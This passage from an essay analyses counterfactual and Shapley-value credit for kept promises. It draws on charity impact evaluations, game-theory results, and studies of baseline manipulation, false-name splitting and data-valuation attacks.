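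A kept-promise score is also an average over cases that the promiser selects, so it has the first of these problems. Replacing it with average credit per promise would create another, because a promiser that wanted a high average would make only its most valuable promise and turn down the rest. Only a score based on *total* credit gives it a reason to make every promise that would help.

Totals are awkward for ranking, however, because a large hospital can outrank a better small one. Wang and colleagues fix this by reweighting each hospital's results to match a common population of patients, which leaves the incentives intact. This requires assuming that an untreated patient fares the same whichever hospital turned them away. That seems reasonable for surgery, but less so for promises measured against a no-promise baseline, because two suppliers can differ greatly in what they would do about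 the same delivery without a promise.

The other difficulty is that the hospital may know more than the regulator. An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for the cases the hospital selects. Suppose a supplier handles many deliveries, each worth 10 and with no substitute. Without a promise, it is certain to make half of them and has a 40% chance of making each of the others. The scorer cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it uses the average of 70% for all deliveries and credits every kept promise with 3.

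If guaranteeing a doubtful delivery costs the supplier 4, the supplier should guarantee it, because the guarantee adds 6. But the supplier would earn only 3 for it, so it promises only the certain deliveries and collects 3 for each, although those promises add nothing. This happens even though the scorer's estimate of 70% was correct for the deliveries as a whole.

Wang and colleagues show that in their model the loss to patients is at most twice the average gap between the regulator's baseline and the one the hospital knows. They also tested the formulas on records of 300 horses with colic, using a statistical model to estimate how each horse would have fared with and without surgery. When the regulator knew nothing about individual horses and used one average baseline for all of them, a healthy horse that survived surgery looked like a success. The hospital operated on 62% of the horses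 instead of the ideal 24%, and achieved about two-thirds of the possible benefit.

The same shortcut did worse on data from a stroke trial, where it left patients worse off than if none had received the extra drug. Adding demographic information to the baseline made the result slightly worse. So a scorer cannot assume that a more detailed baseline is better.

### What a giving pledge adds

Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, has used counterfactual credit for promises for several years. It credits itself for persuading people to pledge, rather than crediting the pledgers. Its baseline is what pledgers would have donated if they had never come across the organisation.

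The organisation's estimate of what one pledge is worth has several steps, which Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, sets out:

| Step | Amount per pledge |
|---|---|
| Expected donations from pledging to retirement | $100,600 |
| After discounting future donations by 3.5% a year | $60,960 |
| After keeping only the 77% that goes to highly effective charities | $47,192 |
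| After keeping only the 33% that the organisation caused | $15,446 |

The first figure already allows for people who stop giving. Whitfield estimates that 59% of pledgers record donations in their first year, and that this share falls quickly towards a floor of 28%. Those who record donations give about $8,500 a year, and the estimate adds 14% for unrecorded donations. Pledgers don't have to report what they give, so the falling share doesn't exactly measure how many keep their promise. But follow-up surveys found little sign that most of those who record nothing are donating.

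According to the surveys, pledgers would have given about 67% of the money anyway. This accounts for only part of the 85% reduction in the headline figures, from $100,000 to $15,000. The rest comes from the discounts for time and effectiveness, which would apply even if every pledger would have given nothing without the organisation.

Estimating the 33% is the hardest part. Giving What We Can asked pledgers how much they would have donated if they had never encountered it, as a rough percentage in one survey and as an amount to compare with their actual giving in another. Whitfield combined the results with older survey evidence to get 37% for most pledgers. A separate survey of major donors gave 14%. The 33% is the average of these two figures, weighted by how much each group donates. It leaves out pledgers who average more than $1 million a year, because the two who replied said the organisation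 had made no difference to their giving.

Whitfield assumes that the organisation influenced people who did not respond half as much as those who did, and admits having no strong reason for choosing a half. More sceptical assumptions throughout, including a figure of 26% instead of 33%, reduce the value of a pledge to about $5,800.

These surveys ask people to imagine their lives if they had never heard of an organisation they may well like, so the answers are probably not very reliable. One advantage over asking a supplier for its default is that the people reporting the baseline don't get the credit. But the organisation that gets the credit still designs the survey and decides how to analyse it.

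Those decisions can change the estimates a lot. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* describes a comparison of data from 22 organisations that raise money for effective charities. Among those using roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the variation in their counterfactual estimates came from differences in method rather than between their donors. A funder who compared the published figures would largely be comparing survey designs.

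Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, keeps the estimates of roughly $100,000 in lifetime donations and $15,000 in credit per pledge, despite major changes to the model. It finds that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had thought, but that those who stay give more over time. The organisation estimates that it caused $16 million in donations to highly effective charities in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent, up from $6 in 2023–2024.

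These are averages, but a donor deciding whether to give the organisation another dollar needs to know what that dollar would add. In the comments on Giving What We Can's summary of the 2023–2024 evaluation, one reader used another group's analysis to argue that an extra dollar had produced only about $1.06. Whitfield replied that the figure was probably much closer to the average, because the average includes fixed costs such as running the donation platform, while most extra money goes towards finding new pledgers. The organisation has not tried to estimate what an extra dollar produces.

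Crediting the pledgers themselves would involve different baselines. If someone gives $5,000 a year after pledging but would have given the same amount without the pledge, her pledge added nothing, so she gets no counterfactual credit for making it. She still gets counterfactual credit for giving the full $5,000 a year, because the charities would not have had that money if she had kept it for herself.

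### Two promisers and a value of 12

Counterfactual credit gives strange results when several promisers contribute to the same outcome. Suppose two people each promise to help with something worth 12, and both keep their promises.

| | Value with both | Value with only one | Credit to each | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

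If either promiser alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each gets 0 credit even though someone produced the 12. If both are needed, removing either one loses all 12, so each gets credit for 12.

The zeros harm incentives less than they seem to. If each promiser loses 1 by keeping the promise, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to keep it. When both are working, each has a reason to stop, and once one stops, the other's credit rises to 12. But both may stop at once if neither knows what the other is doing.

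The zeros also assume that the spare promiser has nothing else useful to do. Suppose it could do something else worth 5 whenever the other handles the original task. Together they then produce 17. Without the first promiser, the second would have to do the original task and would produce only 12, so the first promiser's credit is 5.

The zeros are a misleading guide to reliability, though. Both promisers did what they said they would, but a stranger who saw only their credit could not tell them from promisers who had never done anything useful.

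Credits need not add up to the total value if their purpose is to guide a decision. When two promises are both needed to produce a value of 12, each promiser wants to know what would be lost if it alone withdrew, and the right answer for each is 12. The usual complaint is that credits of 24 for a value of 12 must involve double counting, but each answer assumes that the other promiser stays, so adding them together answers neither promiser's question.

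Giving What We Can relies on this reply. Some donors might give nothing if either Giving What We Can or GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best, did not exist. Whitfield would count such a donor's full contribution towards Giving What We Can's impact, even though GiveWell could do the same, because Giving What We Can should have an incentive to work with this donor for the full amount, given that GiveWell exists. Whitfield acknowledges that some readers would prefer to divide the credit into shares that sum to 100%.

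I think the reply works for a single organisation deciding what to do while others carry on as they are. It is less convincing when someone has to add up the credits. A funder who paid each promiser its full credit would spend 24 on something worth 12. Giving What We Can divides the credit when partner organisations help bring in pledges. To avoid double counting, it assigns $10,000 per pledge to the work that brings the pledge in and $5,000 to its own work supporting the pledger afterwards, according to its guidance for 2025.

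Full credit can also mislead promisers who could change their plans together. Suppose a project that produces 12 needs two promisers, and each must spend 7, for a total of 14. Each compares its own cost of 7 with a credit of 12 and goes ahead. Neither is wrong about its own choice, because if one withdrew while the other still spent its 7, the net result would fall from −2 to −7. But if both withdrew, it would rise to 0. The alignment proof does not rule this out, since it covers only one agent changing its action at a time. Under the Shapley value, each would be credited with 6, less than its cost of 7, so both could have seen that the project was not worth its cost.

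## The case for sharing credit by the Shapley value

When two promisers produce something worth 12, counterfactual credit totals 24 if both were needed and 0 if either alone would have been enough. Credit by the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, totals 12 in both cases.

To calculate it, imagine that the promisers join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the value rises when it joins. Then average these amounts over every order in which they could join. Two promisers, A and B, can join in only two orders:

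| | A's credit if it joins first | A's credit if it joins second | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The odd totals have gone, but so has some information, because A's share no longer shows whether anything would be lost if A withdrew.

For larger groups, write *v*(S) for the value that would result if only the agents in the set S took part. With *n* agents in all, A's Shapley value is the sum, over every set S that leaves out A, of

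*w*(S) × [*v*(S with A) − *v*(S)], where *w*(S) = *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

and *s* is the number of agents in S. The weight *w*(S) is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before A. The square bracket is A's counterfactual credit if only the members of S are around. A Shapley value is therefore an average of counterfactual credits, and it needs a baseline for each of them.

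In the example of the delivery worth 10, the supplier's no-act credit was 10 without the substitute and 6 with it, so the supplier's Shapley value is the average, 8. The substitute would add 4 if it came first and nothing if it came second, so it gets 2 for being available, although it delivered nothing.

The scorer still has to decide what "without the supplier" means. Under the no-promise baseline, the two credits were 3 and 1.8, so the supplier gets their average, 2.4, and the substitute gets 0.6.

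Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, which Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value that the whole group produces.
- Symmetry: two agents who would add the same amount to every set of others get the same share.
- Null player: an agent who would never add anything gets nothing.
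- Additivity: an agent's share of two projects taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

The usual theory sets the value with nobody present at zero. If it is positive instead, the shares add up to the gain over that value. In the no-promise version of the delivery, the shares of 2.4 and 0.6 add up to 3, because the promisee could already expect 7.

Basteck and Huettner find additivity less compelling than the other three axioms. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that *strong monotonicity* can replace it, which requires that an agent's share not fall if its contribution to every set of others stays the same or rises. This requirement also lets a promiser profit from a lower baseline, though it sounds obvious.

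### Sempere's argument

In the essay *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere recommends the Shapley value to donors and charities that want to count their impact. In one of his examples, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

If Alice and Bob both fund P, each gets counterfactual credit of 15, because P would fail if either withdrew. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each gets only 10, although the total rises from 15 to 20. Shapley values rank the two outcomes correctly, giving each donor 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

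Sempere concludes that donors who maximise counterfactual credit would end up funding P, but that holds only if each expects the other to fund it. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her $1,000 would achieve nothing in P, so she does better to fund Q. Counterfactual credit therefore gives them no reason to leave the worse outcome once they are in it, but it doesn't lead them to it. With Shapley values, each donor does better to fund a separate project whatever the other does, which is an advantage for donors who cannot talk to each other first.

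Sempere also wants equal agents to get equal credit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a counterfactual difference, and the Shapley value gives each half the credit. It divides blame for harm the same way. If ten people each release something dangerous and the first release does all the damage, each can truthfully say the damage would have happened without them, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame.

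Sharing credit is especially useful where a benefit arrives only once enough people act. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, cite footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. The early families who gave it up would have seemed to achieve little, while a family that tipped the balance would have seemed to achieve everything. The Shapley value treats these families alike because it averages what each one adds over all the orders in which they could have stopped.

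Côté and Steuwer think donors to aid projects never have enough information to calculate the Shapley value. With ten promisers, the calculation needs a value for each of the 1,024 possible sets, including the empty one. Simple counterfactual credit needs only eleven values: the total, and the total without each promiser in turn.

Sempere claims more generally, with an informal proof, that agents who each maximise their own Shapley value per dollar will together get the most value for their money. He treats every dollar as a separate agent and assumes that the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get funded first. He argues that larger donors would reach the same result because the order of the agents doesn't matter.

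But an agent's share can depend on what the others are doing. In the earlier case, the spare promiser could leave a task worth 12 to someone else and do another job worth 5. Its share is 6 if it stays and 5 if it leaves, so it stays, whereas under counterfactual credit it would have taken the other job.

### When someone has already committed

A related problem matters more for promises, since people make promises partly so that others can treat something as settled. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can complete P, which produces 15, or fund Q, which produces 10 and wastes Bob's money. Her share is 7.5 if she completes P and 10 if she funds Q, so if she maximises her share, she funds Q even though completing P would produce more.

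One reply is that Bob no longer has a decision to make, so Alice should treat his payment as part of the environment. She is then the only agent in the calculation, which makes the Shapley value equal to counterfactual credit, so she gets 15 for completing P and 10 for funding Q.

Another way to get the right answer is to keep Bob in the calculation but value each set of agents by the best it could still achieve. Alice alone could achieve 10, and Bob alone nothing, because his money is stuck in a half-funded project. Alice's share is then (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5 if she completes P, and (10 + 10)/2 = 10 if she funds Q.

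This works because the values for Alice alone, Bob alone and nobody are the same whichever project she chooses. Only the joint value changes, and her share changes by half that amount. The Shapley value also fixes the example with the spare promiser, whose share becomes 8.5 for leaving and 6 for staying.

The argument resembles the proof that difference rewards align an agent with its team. Under Shapley values, though, an agent in a group of *n* receives only 1/*n* of the change it makes to the total, where a difference reward would give it the whole change. In a group of ten, a promiser whose extra effort adds 12 to the total receives 1.2 of it. The promiser won't make the effort if that means giving up 2.

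Both versions of the reply give Bob less than the 7.5 he would have had if he had kept his money free until Alice agreed to fund P with him. He gets nothing if he is part of the environment, and 2.5 if he stays in the calculation. Donors who foresee this will try to commit last. Sempere describes an Alice who does this, waiting until Bob has paid and then claiming all 15 for herself, as a reason to average over orders.

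A scorer could assess each decision as it stood when the agent made it. Bob would get 7.5, because Alice was still free at the time, and Alice would get 15. This rewards early commitment and gives Alice the right incentive, but the credits add up to 22.5 for something worth 15.

It can also be hard to tell whether a commitment is settled. A foundation that has paid this year's grant cannot change it, but it may give less next year if it notices that others always leave that charity for it to fund. Treating the foundation's money as part of the environment is reasonable for a single decision that the foundation won't respond to. It is riskier among promisers who deal with each other repeatedly, which is where reputations matter most.

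### A creator who earns most from the worst option

The value in these examples depends on which option Alice chooses, so perhaps her credit should also depend on the options she turned down. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that a large class of fair rules cannot take those options into account, and that this can give people very bad incentives.

A creator can sometimes reach the same result in several ways. A software engineer could build a feature on an existing library or write everything herself. Euler found the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … in 1735 using Newton's identities, and a later proof uses the Pythagorean theorem instead. Does Pythagoras deserve some credit for Euler's result, since Euler could have used his theorem?

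For each way of reaching the result, the model specifies how much value every set of contributors accounts for. The empty set accounts for nothing, and adding people never lowers the value. The creator picks one way, and a rule divides its value among the contributors, giving no one a negative share.

Doron-Arad and Mossel require efficiency and a version of the null player axiom, under which a person gets nothing if they would add nothing in *any* of the possible ways. They replace additivity with a weaker condition, submodularity. Any two value functions can be used to form two new ones, one from the larger of their values at every point and one from the smaller. Submodularity requires that a person's credits under the new functions add up to no more than their credits under the original two. This is meant to prevent overlapping contributions from earning extra credit. Every additive rule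 meets this condition.

They also want the rule to give the creator the right incentive. If there is at least one way she could contribute something, every way that earns her the most credit should also have the highest total value. They prove that no rule can meet both this condition and the other three.

In their example, with round numbers, the engineer can use the library and get a product worth 100, all of it due to the library's author, or write her own code and get a product worth 1, all of it due to her. The rule must give her 0 if she uses the library, because she adds nothing to that product, and 1 if she doesn't. She therefore earns more by making the less valuable product. With other numbers, the product she prefers can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

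The incentive to avoid other people's work remains even when the two products are equally good. The engineer then gets all the credit for writing her own code and none for using the library, so if she cares about credit, she will duplicate what already exists.

Doron-Arad and Mossel call a rule *counterfactual-dependent* if the credit for the chosen way can change when we set the values of all the unchosen ways to zero and leave every value under the chosen way unchanged. They prove that efficiency and submodularity rule out this dependence.

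The proof is short if the rule is additive. The value function is the sum of two parts, one with the values under the chosen way and one with the values under all the others. The second part is zero under the chosen way, so by efficiency the shares from it sum to zero. Since no share can be negative, each of them is zero. By additivity, all the credit comes from the first part, and the values under the unchosen ways have no effect.

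This doesn't rule out baselines, as Doron-Arad and Mossel point out. The value that B would have produced without A is also counterfactual, but it belongs to the chosen way, and the Shapley value uses it. The theorem lets a scorer decide how to define such values.

For example, the scorer might think that somebody else would have built the product on the library without the engineer, and so set the value without her at 100 whichever way she chooses. She could produce 1 by herself. Her Shapley value is then 0.5 if she uses the library and −49 if she writes her own code, so she has the right incentive. The theorem doesn't cover this game, because adding her can lower the value and her credit can be negative.

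A scorer can classify a promiser's default either way. In this example, the supplier's default is to promise nothing and deliver with probability 0.7. If the scorer treats this as another option the supplier could have chosen, a rule that meets these conditions must ignore it. If the scorer treats it as the value without the promise, it becomes part of the game and cuts the supplier's share from 8 to 2.4. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either treatment.

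Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a rule that doesn't have to be submodular can give the right incentive, by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed in any of the possible ways. The engineer would get 50 for using the library and 0.5 for her own code. But anyone whose work could have been slightly useful would get as much as the person who did nearly everything.

The example also depends on giving the engineer no credit for her choice. If the library is worth nothing to customers until she selects it and fits it into a product, both contributors are needed. The Shapley value then gives her 50 for using it, and the problem disappears. Many promisers add something similar when they rely on other people's work, so the worst case is probably uncommon. The weaker tendency to prefer one's own work could remain, because she would still write her own code if the result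 were worth more than 50.

### The share still depends on the baseline

An average over many baselines might seem harder to manipulate than a single baseline. Suppose the total is 12 with both A and B, 8 with only A, 6 with only B, and 4 with neither. A adds 4 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 5. B adds 2 or 4, so its share is 3.

Now A makes every value without A look 2 lower, or actually makes it 2 lower:

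| | Original values | A lowers every value without A | A lowers only the value of B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B alone | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A's share | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B's share | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the second column, A's share rises by the full 2, although the two still produce 12. A would also have gained 2 under simple counterfactual credit, going from 12 − 6 = 6 to 12 − 4 = 8, so the Shapley value offers no protection here.

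The same is true for any number of agents. Suppose A lowers the value of every set of agents without A by *d*, and leaves the value of every set with A unchanged. In any order of joining, A contributes *v*(S with A) − *v*(S), where S is the set of agents who joined before A. The first term is unchanged and the second is lower by *d*, so A's contribution is higher by *d* in every order. The average over all orders is therefore also higher by *d*, so A gains exactly *d*.

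No other agent's share changes. If another agent joins before A, the values just before and after it joins both fall by *d*, so their difference stays the same. If it joins after A, neither value changes.

This follows from strong monotonicity. An agent's contribution can rise because it does more or because the others would achieve less without it, and under the axiom its share does not fall in either case.

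In the second column, B has no reason to complain because its share is still 3. A's extra 2 comes from whoever pays for the credit, or from the standing of promisers outside the group who compete with A on their scores. When A can lower only one baseline, as in the third column, A gains 1 and B loses 1. B then has a reason to object, and it may know enough about its own abilities to do so convincingly.

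The third column also shows when averaging helps. If A can misstate only what all the others would achieve together, and there are *n* agents, that baseline has a weight of 1/*n*. In a group of ten, lowering it by 2 gains A 0.2, compared with 2 under simple counterfactual credit. So a Shapley score is harder to manipulate than simple counterfactual credit when a promiser can influence only a few of the baselines, but not when one act, such as driving away a substitute that everyone would have relied on, lowers all of them by the same amount.

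A promiser also has a reason to drive away competitors who would take its place. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job worth 100 that needs one person. With a single applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. With two equally good applicants, the organisation gets about 67 and each applicant about 17, and with three, each applicant gets about 8. An applicant who persuaded the other two to look elsewhere would get six times as much credit, even if the same person would have done the job anyway.

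### Spoiled tests and overstated abilities

Researchers have tested this kind of manipulation in machine learning, where they can measure some of the baselines by experiment. In collaborative training, several organisations build a model together without sharing their raw data. A server then retrains the model on different subsets of the data to work out how much each part contributed. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* that the organisations supply the data for these retraining runs, and may not supply the same data they used to build the model.

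The server in their experiments values each block of data separately, so a run with only some of an organisation's blocks serves as a baseline for the rest. The attacker spoils its data in runs where a worse model would increase its credit. In one of the three settings, it also secretly uses its whole dataset in some runs where a better model would help. The attack doesn't change the finished model.

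In 90 trials with three organisations, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by an average of 139%, 106% and 210% in the three settings. The other organisations together lost exactly what the attacker gained. Simple difference credit did worse: in the first setting, the attack added 1.99 to the attacker's difference credit but 0.42 to its Shapley value. This fits with the smaller weight that the Shapley value gives to any one baseline.

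The attack also led the server to choose worse data. When the server kept only the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, the attack lowered the resulting model's accuracy in the first setting from 89.9% to 83.5%.

Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, Truth-Shapley, that calculates each organisation's total from runs that use either all of its data or none of it. The runs that serve as an organisation's baseline therefore use none of its data, and in every other run a better model increases its credit. The attack gained nothing against this rule. The guarantee assumes that each organisation believes its real dataset is the best it could supply.

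Truth-Shapley would help less with promises than with model training. The server can run the training without an organisation, and the organisation cannot interfere, but nobody can observe what would have happened last Friday without the supplier.

Agents can also exaggerate what they would contribute. *Coalitional Games with Stochastic Characteristic Functions and Private Types* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a project with two tasks, a deadline, and two workers who could do each task. Only the workers know how quickly they tend to finish. A group's value is the highest probability that its members can meet the deadline.

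One of the better workers finishes on time three times out of four. If everyone is honest, her Shapley value is 47/192, or about 0.24. If she says she always finishes on time, it rises to 67/192, or about 0.35, though she works no faster.

Zhao and colleagues try basing her share on how long she actually takes. They prove that, under this rule, workers who get a task do best by telling the truth. But reserve workers can still gain by exaggerating, because the scorer never sees how long they would have taken.

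The substitute in the delivery example is a reserve worker of this kind. Its share of 2 depends on the claim that it would have brought something worth 4, and nobody tests this claim if the supplier delivers. If it convinced the scorer that the figure was 8, its share would double to 4 and the supplier's would fall from 8 to 6. The Shapley value therefore gives the supplier a reason to understate the value of what the substitute would have brought, and the substitute a reason to overstate it. The scorer may still learn something from their disagreement.

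Zhao and colleagues then construct a modified Shapley value that makes honesty the best policy for all the workers, but it pays out more in total than the project is worth.

### One promiser with several names

Shapley values depend on who counts as a separate agent. Sempere gives a made-up example in which an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one agent, it and the charity share credit for the extra vaccinations equally, so the charity gets 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all indispensable, the charity is one of eleven contributors and gets only about 45,000, even though nobody has done anything differently.

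A promiser can exploit Shapley sharing by opening extra accounts. Suppose A and B are both needed for something worth 1, so each gets 1/2. A then splits into two accounts, each of which promises half of A's work. All three accounts are now needed, so each gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3. For the joint value of 12, A's credit rises from 6 to 8 and B's falls from 6 to 4.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) use this example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no rule can both give every reported identity its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody ever gains by splitting into several identities.

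If *n* agents are all needed and one of them splits into *k* identities, its credit is multiplied by

*nk* / (*n* + *k* − 1).

With two agents and two identities, the factor is 4/3, which raises the promiser's share from 1/2 to 2/3. As *k* grows, the factor approaches *n*, and the promiser collects nearly everything. Each new identity adds less than the one before. For the joint value of 12, the second identity gains A 2, the third 1, and the fourth 0.6. If opening an account costs 1.5, A will stop at two identities.

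Splitting also raises A's credit when either promiser alone would have been enough. If A opens a second account that makes the same promise, three identities could each produce the 12, so each gets 4 and A again gets 8 in total. Simple counterfactual credit is also vulnerable to splitting. It would give all three identities nothing in this case, but if all three were needed, it would give each of them 12, doubling A's credit from 12 to 24.

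Burnat and Davidson measured the gains in a simulated market with eight providers of training data. A provider that split its data among three accounts increased its total Shapley payment by a factor of 1.60. The formula would give 2.4 for eight indispensable providers. The measured factor is probably lower because one provider's data can partly replace another's. Adding copies of the data raised the factor to 1.74.

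Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". According to Burnat and Davidson, Lee and colleagues' remedy works when a provider only divides up a fixed set of data, but doesn't cover cases where the provider also copies or rewrites it.

Burnat and Davidson's own remedy is to group data that seem to belong together, calculate Shapley values for the groups, and divide each group's share among its accounts. They prove that a provider gains nothing by splitting its account if the split leaves the groups and their contents unchanged, and if the new accounts together always get the same fraction of a group's share as the single account would have.

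In the simulation, grouping similar items cut the factor gained by copying from 1.74 to 0.96, so copying no longer helped. Grouping didn't stop a provider from gaining by splitting its data among accounts without overlap, and the factor for that stayed at about 1.6. Only a reliable record of who owned each account stopped it. Looser matching raised the factor to 1.84 because it sometimes merged the data of unrelated providers.

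Promises are likely to resemble the case without overlap. A supplier could use one account to promise to pack the goods and another to promise to transport them, and the scorer could not tell from the promises that both accounts had the same owner. The scorer would have to check identities or make them expensive.

### What a group cannot gain by rearranging its credit

The Shapley value resists some manipulation by groups. Basteck and Huettner prove that a group cannot increase its members' combined share by moving credit around among themselves, as long as the group's joint value and everything outsiders would add stay the same. They call this *reallocation-proofness*. A group also cannot gain by understating what it can achieve together, if all other values stay the same.

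These two protections can replace additivity in Shapley's original list of axioms. For any number of agents other than two, the Shapley value is the only rule that provides both protections and satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

Basteck and Huettner illustrate this with a company that advertises through search engines, display ads and email. Suppose the managers of search and email claim that 12 of their joint sales came from email alone. If they also count those sales whenever email and display ads appear together, display ads still add as much as before. Credit moves from search to email, but the two managers' combined share doesn't change.

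This resistance also means that some rearrangements don't change anyone's credit. Suppose four promisers work in two pairs, and each pair produces 12. Everyone gets 6 whether the pairs are A with B and C with D, or A with C and B with D. Fried (2026) proves in *What Semivalues Cannot See* that such hidden differences are possible with four or more agents, and that no other way of weighting contributions by the number of others in the set reveals them. Someone who saw only the credits could not tell who would suffer if A broke its promises. Examining what each pair adds jointly would reveal the difference in this case, but according to Fried, that test can still miss some rearrangements in groups of six or more.

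The protection fails when a manipulation changes what outsiders seem to add. Suppose the search and email managers credit email with the extra 12 when it appears alone, but not when it appears with display ads. Display ads then seem to add 12 less to email than before. With three agents, that comparison has a weight of one sixth, so display ads lose 2 and the two managers together gain 2. The protection also fails when a promiser lowers its own baseline, because that changes what the others could achieve without it.

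A stronger requirement would be that no group can ever gain in this way, even when it changes what outsiders seem to add. Basteck and Huettner prove that, except with two agents, dividing the total equally among everyone is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this requirement. Equal division needs no baseline, so there is none to manipulate, but an agent that contributed nothing gets the same share as everyone else.

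## How a promiser can lower its own baseline

A scorer who wants to reward promisers for the difference they make still needs a baseline. In the delivery example, the credit is (1 − *p*)(10 − *s*), where *p* is the chance that the supplier would deliver without promising and *s* is what the substitute would bring. With *p* at 0.7 and *s* at 4, the credit is 1.8. The supplier earns more if either number falls. It can lower the baseline by making either number look smaller or by actually reducing it.

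### More credit for the same delivery

The easiest method is to lie about the default. If the supplier persuades the scorer that it would have delivered with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7, the baseline falls from 8.2 to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, and the credit rises to 4.8.

The supplier could instead remove the substitute, perhaps by buying up its stock. The promisee would then get nothing whenever the supplier failed to deliver, so the baseline would be 7 and the credit would be 3. The supplier could get the same score by persuading the scorer that there had never been a substitute, but the promisee would still have a backup.

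The supplier could also stop making deliveries it hasn't promised. The baseline is then only the substitute's 4, and the credit is 6. If the supplier also drives off the substitute, the baseline is 0 and the credit is 10.

| What the supplier does | Credit for a kept promise | Promisee gets if the supplier keeps a promise | Promisee gets on average if there is no promise | Promisee gets if the supplier breaks a promise |
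|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 10 | 8.2 | 4 |
| Claims a default of 0.2 | 4.8 | 10 | 8.2 | 4 |
| Drives off the substitute | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Stops unpromised deliveries | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Stops unpromised deliveries and drives off the substitute | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A kept promise brings the promisee 10 in every row, so the damage doesn't appear in the rounds that earn the credit. The lie harms only the score, though people who rely on the score may then choose the wrong supplier. The other changes destroy value in rounds without a promise. Because the baseline is the value of such a round, the average loss per round equals the gain in credit, which is 1.2 for driving off the substitute, 4.2 for stopping unpromised deliveries, and 8.2 for both.

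Driving off the substitute also does harm when a promise fails. If the supplier keeps 95% of its promises, the promisee loses 4 in one of every twenty promised rounds, or 0.2 per round on average. Anyone else who used the substitute loses too.

The two real changes reinforce each other. An ordinary supplier gains 1.2 by driving off the substitute, but a supplier that has already stopped making unpromised deliveries gains 4.

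Better measurement would expose the lie but confirm the credit of 6, because a supplier that no longer delivers without a promise really does add 6 by promising. To object, the scorer has to look at how the baseline got so low. A kept-promise score would not reveal the problem either, because the supplier has broken no promises.

Under the no-act baseline, the supplier gains nothing by misstating or changing its default, because the calculation doesn't use *p*. It can still raise its credit from 6 to 10 by driving off the substitute.

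### Choosing promises that the scorer has misjudged

A supplier can also gain without lying or changing anything by choosing promises for which the scorer's baseline is too low. The supplier that guaranteed only its certain deliveries did this, even though the scorer's estimate was right on average.

Correcting the average error would therefore not help. The supplier's gain depends on how widely the estimates vary and how much the supplier knows about their errors. Choosing misjudged promises wastes value only when they are less useful than others the supplier could have made.

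Promisers can also select by timing. In *demand response* programmes, electricity companies pay customers to use less when demand peaks, and usually measure the reduction against each customer's past consumption. Peak consumption is the harm here, so a customer lowers its baseline, in the sense used so far, by raising the consumption figure it is measured against.

Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, study programmes that pay customers for using less than their baseline but do not charge them for using more. They prove that a customer will cut back only if the baseline is above a certain threshold.

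For example, suppose a household normally uses 5 units in the peak hour but could manage with 3, at a sacrifice worth $0.30, and the programme pays $0.25 for each unit below the baseline. The household will cut back only if its baseline is above 4.2, where the payment exceeds $0.30. With a baseline of 4, it would earn only $0.25, so it carries on as usual. With a baseline of 6, it cuts back and earns $0.75, including $0.25 for a unit it was never going to use. Customers whose baselines are too low stay out while those whose baselines are too high take part, so the measured reductions can exceed the real ones even if the baselines are right on average.

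Firms that bid for such payments can select and manipulate at the same time. In *Incentivizing Demand Response Using Auctions*, Chen and Zhu report that an evaluation that ignores strategic bidding by Taiwanese steel producers overstates how much electricity they save.

### Promising not to do harm

An agent can also promise to refrain from something. Suppose a promisee has something worth 10, and an agent acquires the means to destroy it. If the agent would destroy it half the time without a promise, the no-promise baseline is 5. The agent then earns 5 in credit by promising not to destroy it and keeping its word, while an agent that was never dangerous earns nothing for the same restraint.

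The no-act baseline is worse, because "not doing the promised act" now means destroying the thing, so the dangerous agent earns a credit of 10. The no-promiser baseline handles this case well. Without the agent, the promisee would still have 10, so the credit is 0. If the promisee has spent 1 on protection against the agent, the credit is −1. But the same baseline lets a supplier raise its credit from 6 to 10 by driving off a substitute.

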